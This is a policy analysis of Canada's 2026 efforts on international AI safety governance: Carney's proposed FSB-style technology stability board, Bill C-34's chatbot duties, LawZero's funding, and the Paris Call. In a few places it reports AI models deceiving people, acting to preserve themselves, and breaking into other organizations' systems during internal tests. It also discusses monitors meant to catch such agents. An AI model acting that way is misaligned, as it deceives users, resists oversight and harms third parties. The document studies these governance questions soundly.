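Countries follow the standards partly because their own officials helped write them and could have blocked them. Poor reviews are also public, so investors can read them. Supervisors have a stake in each other's rules, since a badly run foreign bank can bring down local ones, and they can make it harder for banks from lax countries to open branches. But these pressures sometimes fail. The United States missed the January 2023 date for the last part of the Basel III capital rules, the main set of reforms after the crisis, and other countries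 could do little except complain or delay adopting the rules themselves.

### What happened to the biggest banks

In November 2011 the FSB published a list of 29 banks whose failure could damage the global financial system. The Basel Committee had developed a method for scoring banks on their size, complexity, cross-border business, links to other institutions and how hard they would be to replace. A bank on the list has to hold extra capital, meaning money from shareholders that can absorb losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. The requirement starts at 1 percent of the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more, and rises with the bank's score. For a bank with $1 trillion of such assets, 1 percent is $10 billion.

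The Royal Bank of Canada joined the list in 2017, in the group with a 1 percent capital surcharge. The FSB had no power to make the bank raise capital, but OSFI did. OSFI already required the same 1 percent from Canada's six largest banks, so the listing changed little in practice. In the United States, the Federal Reserve imposes the surcharge, usually at a higher rate than the international formula gives. The FSB's role is to get countries to agree on which banks belong on the list and what the minimum surcharge should be, so that no country gains business by being lenient.

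The process was also slow. G20 leaders asked for tougher treatment of such banks in 2009, the list came in 2011, and the surcharge took full effect only in January 2019. By then, every frontier AI model from 2011 would have been obsolete. A technology stability board could use the FSB's structure but would need a much faster timetable.

The FSB can pass on warnings more quickly than it makes rules. Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) reported in April 2026 that it was preparing to share insights about Mythos, an advanced Anthropic model. PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* reported that at the end of August the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, warned that increasingly autonomous systems could exploit weak cybersecurity and spread disruption through the financial system. He urged regulators to make the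 safe release of advanced models a priority. The FSB already deals with frontier AI where it threatens banks, but the officials who sit on it supervise financial firms and have no authority over the companies that build the models. That is a fair argument for a separate board.

### Three designs for an AI body

Carney's comparison, the joint statement and Solomon's remarks of 22 September point to three rather different institutions.

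| Design | Main job | Who tests models | Closest existing body |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSB-style board | Agree on standards and review how members apply them | National authorities, or companies under their supervision | The FSB |
| The joint statement's institution | Set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold | Independent evaluators | Roughly, the International Atomic Energy Agency without its inspectors |
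| Solomon's version | Evaluate models before release | The board | A medicines regulator |

Solomon's version is the most ambitious, and it departs furthest from the FSB, which does not examine a bank's new products. The board he described would need its own evaluators or laboratories working for it, and companies would have to give them access to unreleased models. He may have been compressing a more modest plan, in which the board agrees on the tests and national bodies run them. BNN Bloomberg's slightly garbled paraphrase of him says the board would "evaluate AI models for testing", which could mean either.

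Others called for similar tests without saying that one body should run them. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, argued that companies should release new systems only after independent testing against agreed thresholds. They also pointed to a different example from finance, the Global Financial Innovation Network, through which regulators in different countries test new financial products together. They suggested that a small group of countries try something similar for AI and share the results openly. In Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published in November, policymakers, researchers and developers committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. A board of any of these types would need such a framework.

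### A hypothetical model crosses a threshold

Suppose an American company finishes training a new model, and its staff find that it can break into a well-defended corporate network without human help. Suppose too that governments had already agreed to treat this ability as a capability threshold. This case and some of the details below are invented, because nobody has written the rules for any of these bodies.

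With an FSB-style board, an American agency would test the model, or supervise the company's own tests, using a standard the board had already agreed on. The American member would decide whether to share the result with foreign governments. Central bankers share sensitive information this way, but they have had decades to build trust. Only the U.S. government could stop the release in the United States. Other members could keep the model out of their own markets if their laws allowed it. A peer review could later find that the United States had not applied the standard, but by then the model might have been on sale for a year.

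Under the joint statement, the company would have independent evaluators test the model before release, perhaps with methods supplied by the new institution. Once the model crossed the threshold, the institution would call a meeting of states. If its membership followed the list of signatories, that meeting would include Kenya and Moldova, neither of which has a seat on the FSB. The states could ask the company to wait, but they could not block the release. They could also use the time to warn hospitals and power companies to fix their systems, which may help more than a request. For the first few days, only the company would know what its model can do, so the meeting would depend on its goodwill unless American law or a contract obliged it to report.

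In Solomon's version, the company would give the board's evaluators access to a model before release, so the board would be the first outsider to know about it. The evaluators would run their own tests and decide whether the model was fit for use. National law would determine whether an unfavourable verdict stopped the release. If the United States made the board's approval a condition of release, this would be by far the strongest of the three designs. Otherwise the verdict would be advice, though the company might be embarrassed to ignore it, and its insurers and large customers might act on it.

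In every version of the board, only the United States government can reliably stop an American company from releasing a model at home. It can also block a release abroad, as it did with Anthropic's models in June. No international body took part in that decision.

### Can it work without the United States and China?

The main objection to Carney's proposal is that the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, and neither government signed the joint statement. The FSB works through regulators who have power over their own banks. OSFI, for example, can order the Royal Bank of Canada to hold more capital, so an agreement that OSFI supports has consequences. A board made up of the countries that signed would be like an FSB whose members had hardly any of the world's big banks.

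Neither absence was about to end in the autumn. Trump had rejected international control of AI at the UN in September, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he did so again at the Shenzhen summit on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that President Xi Jinping urged the United States and China to address AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control. Xi's position is more encouraging for Carney than Trump's, but an agreement between Washington and Beijing might leave no role for a Canadian board.

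Carney has tried to bring both countries in. He named them on Saint-Pierre as nations that needed to join forces with Canada and France, and he raised AI governance in Shenzhen with both in attendance. Including them fits his model, the FSB, which has both as members, but that leaves open what the board should do if they refuse.

The Trump administration might accept a technology stability board that seemed as harmless as the FSB, which issues no binding rules. American officials appointed by Trump have been willing to use the FSB for work on AI. In *Opening Remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence*, delivered at an FSB event in July, Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, discussed a draft FSB report on how to adopt AI responsibly. The FSB hoped to finish it later in the year "as a U.S. G-20 deliverable". So less than three months before Trump told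 the UN that he rejected a "globalist scheme", his administration was promoting international guidance on AI as an achievement of its own G20 year. But guidance on adopting AI places little burden on developers, whereas a standard for releasing frontier models could delay a product worth billions, and the administration objects to constraints of that kind.

Governments outside the United States could also use access to their markets as leverage. A foreign bank must satisfy Canadian supervisors before it opens a branch in Toronto, and a group of countries could similarly let companies sell only models that had passed the board's tests. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can already ask a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model from the EU market, and can fine it for refusing. This is the best answer to the objection so far, but a ban on sales would not stop a company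 from building a dangerous model or protect anyone from an attack launched elsewhere. Countries that fear losing access to models themselves, as Carney evidently did in June, would also find it hard to threaten a ban.

Companies might agree to take part voluntarily, since several of their leaders wanted a slower pace in September. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked Washington to loosen antitrust restrictions so that rival companies could work together on safety, a request that Aidan Gomez of Cohere called a red flag, according to The Canadian Press. Gomez feared regulatory capture, in which regulated companies end up writing the rules. A public board would partly address his concern because governments would choose the thresholds, but it would still depend on companies continuing to cooperate after a test went badly for them.

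The objection nearly rules out a board that is supposed to approve or block releases, as Solomon's version might. It matters less for one that agrees on testing methods and passes on warnings, since Canada, Norway and Germany can do both among themselves and let others join later. Even that smaller board would start with less than the FSB had in 2009, when members already had banking supervisors with legal powers and the G20 only had to get them to work together. The Canadian AI Safety Institute cannot order a company to do anything, so if Carney wants an FSB for AI, he will also need an AI regulator with legal powers like those OSFI has over banks.

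## What laws, money and expertise does Canada bring to AI safety?

The chatbot rules that Solomon cited on 23 September 2026 are in Bill C-34, which Parliament had not passed by early December. The rules would not require anyone to test a frontier AI model before release. The $150 million for Yoshua Bengio's research is a better example of Canada taking a lead, though it pays for an approach that nobody has yet shown to work on the most capable models.

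### The chatbot rules

The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. The bill would create two laws, one imposing safety duties on online companies and the other setting up a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, according to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*. Marc Miller, the minister of Canadian identity and culture, is responsible for the bill. Global News reported in a review of Solomon's first year that he often deferred to Miller on questions such as age limits for chatbots.

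Most of the public argument has been about a different part of the bill, which would keep children under 16 off some social media. The duties for chatbots are less well known. According to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), a law firm's summary, the company running a chatbot would have to:

- reduce the risk that the chatbot passes on harmful content, in seven categories that include incitement to violence and content that induces children to harm themselves;
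- interrupt the conversation when a user talks of suicide, self-harm or seriously hurting someone, and direct the user to a crisis service where a human being is available at that moment;
- reduce the risk that the chatbot poses as a human or a licensed professional, manipulates users into emotional attachment, or encourages self-harm or violence;
- publish a digital safety plan, including the company's own assessment of these risks.

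The Commission could impose penalties of up to $10 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For offences such as defying one of its orders, a court could impose up to $20 million or 5 percent.

DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) calls the crisis rule "almost certainly a direct response" to the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had known about the shooter's chatbot activity months earlier but had not told the police. Solomon and three other ministers summoned its executives to Ottawa afterwards. The bill would require a company to publish its criteria for alerting the police, "if any". That wording seems to allow a company to have no criteria, although the Commission would issue guidelines on when to alert the police, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the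 proposed Safe Social Media Act*.

The House of Commons debated the bill in October and sent it to its heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November (Geist, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, 2026). By 5 December the committee had one day of public testimony left and expected to take up amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). The Liberals have a majority, so the bill will probably pass in some form, but the Senate must approve it too.

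Jacob Mantle, a Conservative MP, told the House that by the government's own estimates it would take 12 to 18 months, or more, to appoint the regulator, called the Commission, and have it issue rules. The bill also leaves to later regulations the number of users that would bring a chatbot under the law. If the bill passes in the spring of 2027, companies may not face the full chatbot duties before late 2028. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the founder of the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step whose effect would depend on the details, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026).

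### Do the rules reach frontier models?

The bill's duties apply to chatbots that run on frontier models, but not to the models themselves. The bill defines a "chatbot service" as an AI system that the public can use through a website or app, that holds human-like conversations and that can simulate a relationship over many sessions. ChatGPT and Claude would presumably qualify. The duties probably would not cover a company that only sold a model to banks for use inside their own software, or one that kept its model in its laboratory. The OpenAI models that broke into other organizations' systems in 2026 did so during internal tests, where none of these duties would have applied.

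The bill also addresses different harms. It covers what a chatbot says to its user, whereas the leaders who signed the joint statement worried about models that get around safeguards and gain access to other people's computers. A model able to shut down a hospital's network could still comply with every duty listed in the bill, such as the duty not to pose as a doctor.

| | Testing in the joint statement | Chatbot duties in Bill C-34 |
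|---|---|---|
| Covers | Frontier AI models | Chatbots open to the public |
| When | Before release | While the service is running |
| Who assesses the risk | Independent evaluators | The company, with the Commission checking that it complies |
| Risks | Safety and security in general | Harmful content and listed kinds of behaviour |
| Penalties | None | Up to 3 percent of revenue, or 5 percent for offences |

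The bill has penalties, which the joint statement lacks. Cabinet could extend the bill by regulation to other kinds of chatbot behaviour, so a determined government might try to include helping users hack or make weapons. The Commission could also order companies to give data to researchers it has accredited. This is the closest the bill comes to independent evaluation, but it concerns services that people are already using.

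Solomon had pointed to another law two weeks earlier, on 9 September, the day after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could "kill us all". Solomon told reporters that the dangers had regulatory and technical solutions. His regulatory example was privacy legislation and a new regulator with "the power to hold these big companies to account", according to CP24's *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears*. A privacy regulator can fine a company for misusing personal data, but it would do little about a model that nobody can control.

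### How much money is it?

Solomon and his colleagues cited three sums in 2026, all in Canadian dollars. Two of them overlap.

| For | Amount | Who pays | Period | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero, Bengio's non-profit | Up to $300 million | Canada and Germany | None given | The amount |
| Bengio's work, as Solomon described it on 23 September | $150 million | Canada | None given | Apparently nothing, as this looks like Canada's half of the $300 million |
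| Canadian AI Safety Institute | $50 million | Canada | None given | Unclear |

LawZero (2026) announced the joint funding on 16 September as a commitment of "up to" $300 million. Others soon omitted this limit. Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, wrote that the organization had "secured" $300 million, and a week later Solomon spoke of investing $150 million, Canada's half, according to Global News' *Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety, minister says* (2026). If LawZero receives less than the maximum, Canada's share should fall too.

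The idea of supporting LawZero predated the September announcement. In February, Canada and Germany had signed a joint declaration on AI that named work like LawZero's as a possible area for cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). The Logic had also reported that Ottawa would back LawZero, before the organization could say how much it was asking for. The amount announced in September was large for an organization that reportedly began with US$30 million from donors.

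Justin Trudeau's government set up the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with $50 million over five years. The Canadian Press reports that the Institute received $50 million in the June 2026 strategy, which could be new money or the original sum announced again. Carney's promise to "expand" the Institute suggests it is new. Either way, it comes to $10 million a year if Canada spends it over five years.

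That funding is small compared with the rest of the strategy, in which Carney promised an additional $700 million to help small and medium-sized businesses get computing power. It is also a third of what Canada has offered LawZero, so the government is putting more money into an outside laboratory than into its own capacity to examine models.

### What would LawZero build?

LawZero's main project is "Scientist AI", a system meant to monitor other AI systems and stop them from doing harm. Companies increasingly sell AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps, and LawZero points to evidence that the models behind them can deceive people or act to preserve themselves. Scientist AI would have no goals and no memory. Bengio wants it to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities, as a scientist might advise on an experiment without running it. If an agent were about to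 run code on a company's server, for example, the company would first ask Scientist AI how likely the code was to cause harm, and the company's software would block the code if the probability were above a limit that people had set. Because Scientist AI would have no goals, it should have no reason to distort its answer.

The monitor has to predict the consequences of an action at least roughly as well as the agent does, or it will miss clever attacks. That takes a capable model and a lot of computing power. Nvidia, the American chip company, donated some computing power in July, as LawZero (2026) announced. The new public money will help pay for dedicated computing in Canada with two data centre companies, Hypertec and 5C. It will also pay for an office in Berlin.

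Even if Scientist AI works, no Canadian law would require companies to use it. A technology stability board could still recommend a reliable monitor to every member, which would give Canada something to offer that doesn't depend on having the biggest AI companies. But a grant for basic research is a slow way to develop such a monitor, and the leaders who signed the joint statement were worried about models that already existed.

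LawZero says it became a non-profit partly to insulate itself from government pressure. Two governments are now promising it far more than its first donors gave, so it will have to show that it can still criticize those governments.

### What can the Institute test?

The Canadian AI Safety Institute can test any model it can obtain, but it has no power to demand one. In June, Carney described the institute's expanded role as advanced research "to evaluate AI models and to track emerging risks" (Prime Minister of Canada, *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada’s new national artificial intelligence strategy*).

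How much the Institute can learn depends on the model. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, the Institute's researchers can run it on their own computers, remove its safeguards and study its inner workings. With a closed model such as Claude, they can only ask it questions as any customer can, unless Anthropic gives them more access. They can't examine an unreleased model unless its developer invites them. The joint statement's signatories wanted outsiders to examine unreleased models, and Canada would need either a law or the company's consent to give evaluators the "sufficient" access the signatories asked for.

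Part of the Institute's work has been funding research elsewhere. In July 2025 it agreed to contribute $1 million, through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, to research run by Britain's AI Security Institute on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend (Government of Canada, 2025). This is a sensible use of a small budget. It buys a few research projects and some goodwill, but it doesn't give Ottawa a team that can test a frontier model in the week before its release.

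### How the government's line changed

Trudeau's government proposed a broader AI law, Bill C-27, which would have updated privacy law and put duties on the companies behind "high-impact" AI systems. His industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, could boast that Canada might be the first country to introduce such legislation. Critics thought the consultations leaned towards business. The government consulted 216 businesses and industry groups but only nine civil society groups, according to an analysis by Andrew Clement of the University of Toronto cited in BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation*. Parliament had not passed the bill when the 2025 election was called.

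In June 2025, in his first speech as minister, Solomon said that Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation", or giving them too much weight. Global News' *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation* reported that he wanted to concentrate on the economic benefits of AI and on protecting data. He argued that the United States and China did not want to accept constraints, and that regulating alone would be a "waste of time" for Canada. He also said that Bill C-27 was "not gone". By December he had decided to bring back its privacy provisions without the wide-ranging rules on AI, according to paNOW's *Carney has sketched the broad strokes of an AI policy* (2025).

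In 2025, Solomon objected mainly to acting alone, so he could promote an international board in September 2026 without contradicting himself. Oddly, when reporters asked about the international effort, he brought up rules that Canada was writing by itself.

Solomon had promised a new national AI strategy for the first quarter of 2026. Carney launched it in June under the name AI for All. It was mainly a plan for growth, which aimed to add $200 billion to the economy and raise AI adoption from about one in ten to nearly two-thirds by 2034. In his speech, Carney listed deepfakes, unsafe chatbots, disinformation, threats to privacy and dependence on foreign suppliers among the risks, but didn't mention that people might lose control of advanced AI. His stated safety priorities for that month's G7 summit at Évian were standards for cloud computing and for protecting children.

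By 16 September, as heads of AI companies called for a slower pace, Solomon was describing the growing appetite for regulation as a "good thing", according to The Canadian Press. His tone had clearly changed since he warned against too much regulation 15 months earlier, but his policies had changed less. Earlier in September, he had announced principles for building data centres, which companies including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic signed voluntarily, and he said the federal government would not enforce them.

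### Canada at the United Nations

Canada's diplomats were working on AI safety before the leaders met in New York in September. David Lametti, the ambassador to the UN since November 2025, said AI took up "between 10 and 15 per cent" of his time, according to The Canadian Press' *UN ambassador Lametti* (2026). In May he hosted the chair of the International AI Safety Report at Canada's mission for an event on how middle powers can encourage the safe use of AI. A year earlier, Canada and Brazil held a panel on AI and inclusion.

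These modest events produced no agreement among governments. But Lametti had noticed the worry, later expressed in the joint statement, that emerging countries, particularly in Asia, would be left behind. He thought the UN was perhaps the only institution that could bring some 190 countries and the big technology companies together on something like equal terms. A board modelled on the Financial Stability Board would exclude most of those countries. Lametti, who is Carney's ambassador, has already heard what they will ask for if Carney wants their support.

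### Could a middle power lead?

Paul Samson, president of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, believed in December 2025 that other governments would welcome it. Representatives of several countries and international organizations had told him they wanted Canada to do more but could not say so publicly. Some were from outside the G7 and wanted a better-connected country to start the conversation. "Canada's a little bit shy", he told The Canadian Press, because of Trump and the American technology companies. His evidence is a second-hand account of private conversations, but it is consistent with how quickly Støre and Stubb found signatories nine months later.

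At a June 2026 meeting in Ottawa where experts discussed a middle-power coalition, one advocate said that people working on frontier models at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also wanted middle powers to step up. The advocate had recently visited California, where these employees said they were "very concerned" about the speed of development, BetaKit reported. Such employees could be useful to a new international body, although their employers decide who gets access to the models.

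A policy adviser at the same meeting was more doubtful about Canada's influence. If Carney called for a pause in AI development, the adviser said, "nothing would happen", because "we don't have the right chips right now". The adviser may have meant the advanced semiconductors used to train AI models, which Canada doesn't make, or bargaining chips. Either reading is true enough. Carney said in his June speech that dependence on foreign computing left Canada without "the leverage to push back". Canada's spending won't change that soon. The 2025 budget included $925.6 million for AI computing, of which $800 million came from money already set aside, and Brian McQuinn of the University of Regina told Global News that the sum was "fairly small" given what AI data centres cost.

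The adviser concluded that Canada needed to build a coalition, not give up. The shortage of chips is a reason not to act alone, but a much weaker reason not to convene others. Norway and Finland, which also have no leading AI company, had shown this by September. A coalition of buyers can also matter to companies in a way that one country of about 40 million people can't.

The complaint about follow-up is harder to answer. In a speech at Davos in January 2026, Carney urged middle powers to work together against greater ones. By June, according to one adviser at the Ottawa meeting, little of substance had come of it. That same week, Carney reportedly agreed at the G7 summit that the United States could lead an AI coalition, after the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had called for one. A prime minister can reasonably prefer to include the United States, but the people in Ottawa wanted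 him to lead an independent coalition.

His September proposal for a technology stability board was more concrete than anything he had offered on AI before, and Canada has some of the resources to pursue it. Bengio is one of the most respected scientists in the field, LawZero has real funding, and governments that distrust both Washington and Beijing can talk to Ottawa. Canada's case is weakest on its own law. It has not proposed requiring companies to test frontier models before release, and other governments will ask why they should do so.

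## What did Canada do between October and December 2026?

Canada renewed an AI security partnership with Britain in October, signed Macron's Paris Call in November and was still pressing for a technology stability board in December. None of the texts it agreed to has a budget or a deadline. Solomon announced only one new sum for AI safety on 3 December, $2 million for cyber defence research, and would not say directly whether the board was going ahead.

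### The partnership with Britain

Solomon was in London on 13 October when the two governments announced the partnership, in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). It extends an agreement on the science of AI safety that they had first announced in May 2024. They promised work in three areas:

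- developing security standards that fit together, so that each country can recognize practices the other has approved;
- sharing more information on AI security, and lessons on making their societies and economies more resilient;
- closer technical work, with regular exchanges on what frontier models can do, what new risks they bring and how to test them.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute and Britain's AI Security Institute would do much of the technical work, and the two governments recommitted to having them work together. The governments made a fairly firm promise of regular exchanges, but agreed only to "explore" lending each other staff and coordinating evaluations. Canada had used the same verb with Norway in March.

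Coordinated evaluations could help Canada more than Britain. The two institutes might divide the tests on one model, with the British checking whether it can break into networks and the Canadians checking whether it deceives its users. The British institute has tested unreleased models by agreement with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so working with it may be the quickest way for Canadian researchers to get access to a frontier model before its release. But the two governments did not promise each other access to models, and a company that gives British testers a model can refuse to let them share it.

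Britain and Canada plan to use the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand, for sensitive reports. This is sensible because the channels exist and officials trust them. It also means that some of what Canada and Britain learn about American models may pass through an alliance that includes the United States, regardless of what Trump says about global rules.

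The department's October announcement also says that Solomon "convened a meeting of like-minded ministers" on 18 September to strengthen cooperation on AI safety. Convening ministers is a form of leadership, but the department does not list who attended or describe any result, and governments tend to describe their own meetings favourably. Still, the meeting was a better example of leadership than chatbot rules, and Solomon could have cited it when reporters asked five days later whether Canada was leading.

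Neither government mentioned the technology stability board in the announcement. It would have fit naturally in their list of what each had recently done for AI security, which included Carney's signature on the joint statement. The British may not have wanted to endorse the board, or the two governments may have listed only things that had already happened.

Solomon went on to Dublin, and on 15 October Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada issued a press release from there with "Canada's global AI leadership" in the title. The release opens with how AI is changing the way countries innovate and with Canada's growing AI capabilities, so the leadership it refers to is probably mostly economic. A press office wrote the title, so it does not show that Solomon had begun to answer yes to the question he had avoided in September.

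### Who signed the Paris Call?

On Monday 9 November, Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call, at the Élysée Palace and by video. He also chaired the discussion, according to 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that about 50 people took part, including the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

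Carney signed the declaration and published it in Ottawa. He and Macron had agreed on Saint-Pierre to keep talking, so Canadian officials may well have helped draft it, but the declaration does not credit any country with writing it.

The list of signatories kept growing. The Prime Minister of Canada's version lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. All except France had signed the joint statement in September, so Macron began with governments that Støre and Stubb had already won over. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government.

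Macron attracted more of the large economies than Støre and Stubb did. Four G7 countries were on the Dutch list of 10 November, compared with two at the September launch. Canada was the only G7 country in both groups, which is useful for a government that wants to bring them together.

Companies also signed the declaration, though none had signed the September statement. Carney's office listed ten, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, the French company Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere. The Dutch list has nine, without the Japanese company Sakana AI. LawZero, a laboratory with Canadian public funding, was one of four civil society organizations on the Canadian list. Cohere's signature is a little surprising, since its chief executive had complained in September that big companies were using safety to shut out competitors.

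### What they promised

The signatories made commitments in three areas. First, they agreed to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, particularly misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and people losing control of a model. They will publish their evaluation results, except for sensitive findings, in a standard format in a shared public repository. They also see a role for the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an existing network of government institutes. Canada and the United States were both founding members in 2024, so technical staff could continue some of this work even while Trump rejects global rules.

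The second area is responsibility. Developers commit to disclosing what their models can do and the risks they know of, and to keeping a way to shut models down, "including during training and internal use". They also acknowledge the risk that people will remove a model's safeguards. Policymakers recognize that the law should make clear who is accountable when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders.

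In the third, governments and companies will share timely information about serious incidents and try to classify them the same way. Governments also commit to secure whistleblower channels, so that people inside a company can report a danger without fear of retaliation.

| | Joint statement, September | Paris Call, November |
|---|---|---|
| Signed by | Governments and the European Commission | Governments and AI companies |
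| Testing by outsiders | "Mandatory" before release | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Models in training or internal use | No specific request | Developers must be able to shut them down |
| Incident reports | Shared between governments | Shared between governments and companies |
| International institution | UN members should explore creating one | Signatories see value in exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
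| Capability thresholds | The institution would convene states when a model crosses one | None |

The Paris Call is stronger than the joint statement in the parts where companies made promises. The leaders could only make requests of Anthropic and OpenAI in September, but both companies signed the Call in November. The promise about internal use also covers the gap in the joint statement that the OpenAI incidents had exposed. A shutdown mechanism might at least have ended those incidents sooner, though someone would have had to notice the problem first.

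The signatories retreated on independent testing. Developers are to support it where appropriate and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already lets outsiders see some of its models could meet this commitment without changing anything. This wording may well have been necessary to get the companies to sign at all. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak, and Stanciuc pointed out that the signatories agreed on no shared limits on risk. An evaluator can therefore report that a model is dangerous, but there is no prior agreement on what level of danger is unacceptable.

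The signatories also retreated on creating an institution. A "cooperation mechanism" could be a new international body or a mailing list for incident reports, and they have not agreed that they need one. They do not mention a technology stability board. Carney signed, so he evidently accepted this wording for now. He may have seen it as an opening for his board, or he may have asked for more and other governments refused.

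The published versions differ by one word: the Élysée and the Dutch government include "verification" in a list of areas where the signatories want immediate results, and Carney's office leaves it out. This is probably because his staff were working from a slightly older draft, not because Canada objected to verification. His office put its version online about an hour before the French one appeared, and Carney had called for verification in a statement he signed in September.

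### What the Paris Call requires of Ottawa

The companies have most of the work to do, but three of the promises give Canada something to do at home, most clearly the one on whistleblower channels. Canada's main federal whistleblower law covers public servants, so a Cohere employee who thought a model was dangerous would probably need a new channel. Ottawa could create one fairly cheaply, and anyone could check in a year whether it had.

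The Canadian AI Safety Institute could begin to keep the promise to publish evaluations by evaluating openly available models. To evaluate closed models, it will depend on the companies that make them or on the British.

The signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities have set or recognized, under those authorities' oversight. Canada has no authority with that power over frontier models. A government with no standards could keep this commitment without doing anything, since there would be nothing to comply with. Canada could instead recognize a British or European standard, which would save years of drafting, but it would still need someone to enforce it.

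### Shenzhen and Bridgetown

Carney took the subject to China the following week and met Xi Jinping on 17 November. They agreed to strengthen cooperation but gave no mechanism or timetable, according to the Canadian summary of the meeting reported by EconoTimes. In his remarks to the Asia-Pacific summit the next day, Carney listed risks to the economy, biosecurity, democracy and human dignity. This list is broader than what either the joint statement or the Paris Call covers, and a board that tried to address all of it would have trouble deciding what to test for.

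The last big meeting of the autumn was a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. The UN and Barbados hosted it together, so it was not a Canadian initiative. The UN's news report, carried by allAfrica as *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), mentions remarks by António Guterres, the Barbadian prime minister Mia Mottley, Macron and the president of Microsoft, but does not mention any Canadians. Canada may have sent officials, but the report would probably have mentioned Carney or Solomon if either had played a prominent part.

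Guterres used the summit to call on UN members to begin talks on a common framework for managing AI risks. It would include shared safety measures and testing approaches, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that can't do these things alone. He wanted the framework within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). None of the autumn's other proposals set a deadline. Guterres was leaving office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide whether to hold anyone to it.

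The framework would overlap a good deal with what Carney wanted from a board, and the main difference is who belongs. Guterres insisted that the UN had the legitimacy to lead because the whole world is represented there, and Mottley complained that small states often have no say in rules that affect them. Barbados, her country, is not a member of the Financial Stability Board, and a technology stability board with the same membership would exclude it too. Mottley also agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and wanted this to be a condition of buying them.

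In a video message, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call to get access to markets. Carney's board would need this kind of leverage over American developers, but there is no public record of Carney asking for it that autumn.

### Solomon on 3 December

Solomon spoke about the board again on Thursday 3 December, to reporters at a cybersecurity conference in Ottawa. CityNews' *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (2026), a Canadian Press story by Anja Karadeglija, reports him saying that Canada believed something needed to be set up very quickly because AI safety and cybersecurity were urgent. Someone then asked whether the board was confirmed or still theoretical, and he did not answer directly. The story gives no date for setting up the board and names no country that had agreed to join.

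Some of the urgency probably came from the occasion, since the minister was speaking at a cybersecurity conference days after an apparent attack on federal systems. The attack affected at least 4,600 people and organizations, along with about 125,000 documents in an online system for export controls. The story does not link the attack to AI, and a board that tests frontier models would have done little to protect the export control system unless the attackers had used such a model.

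Solomon announced $2 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute to study cyber defence. That is 4 percent of the $50 million the Institute received in the June strategy. When reporters asked whether government cyber defence and the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's electronic intelligence agency, also needed more money, he suggested Carney might have more to say soon.

Solomon's tone in December is hard to compare with his tone in September. The Canadian Press quoted some of his own words in September, including "advocating alongside our partners", but its December story put quotation marks only around the board's name, so "very quickly" may be his phrase or Karadeglija's. His argument is easier to compare. In September he described working with others, and in December he added that they needed to hurry. The December argument is still somewhat vague, since saying "something"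 needs to be set up is less specific than calling for a technology stability board.

Solomon's silence on whether the board was confirmed is more revealing than his silence about leadership. A minister may avoid claiming that his country is in charge out of tact, but he has much less reason to hide that other governments have agreed to his prime minister's plan, unless they want to announce it together. Most likely, Carney did not yet have firm agreement from enough of them.

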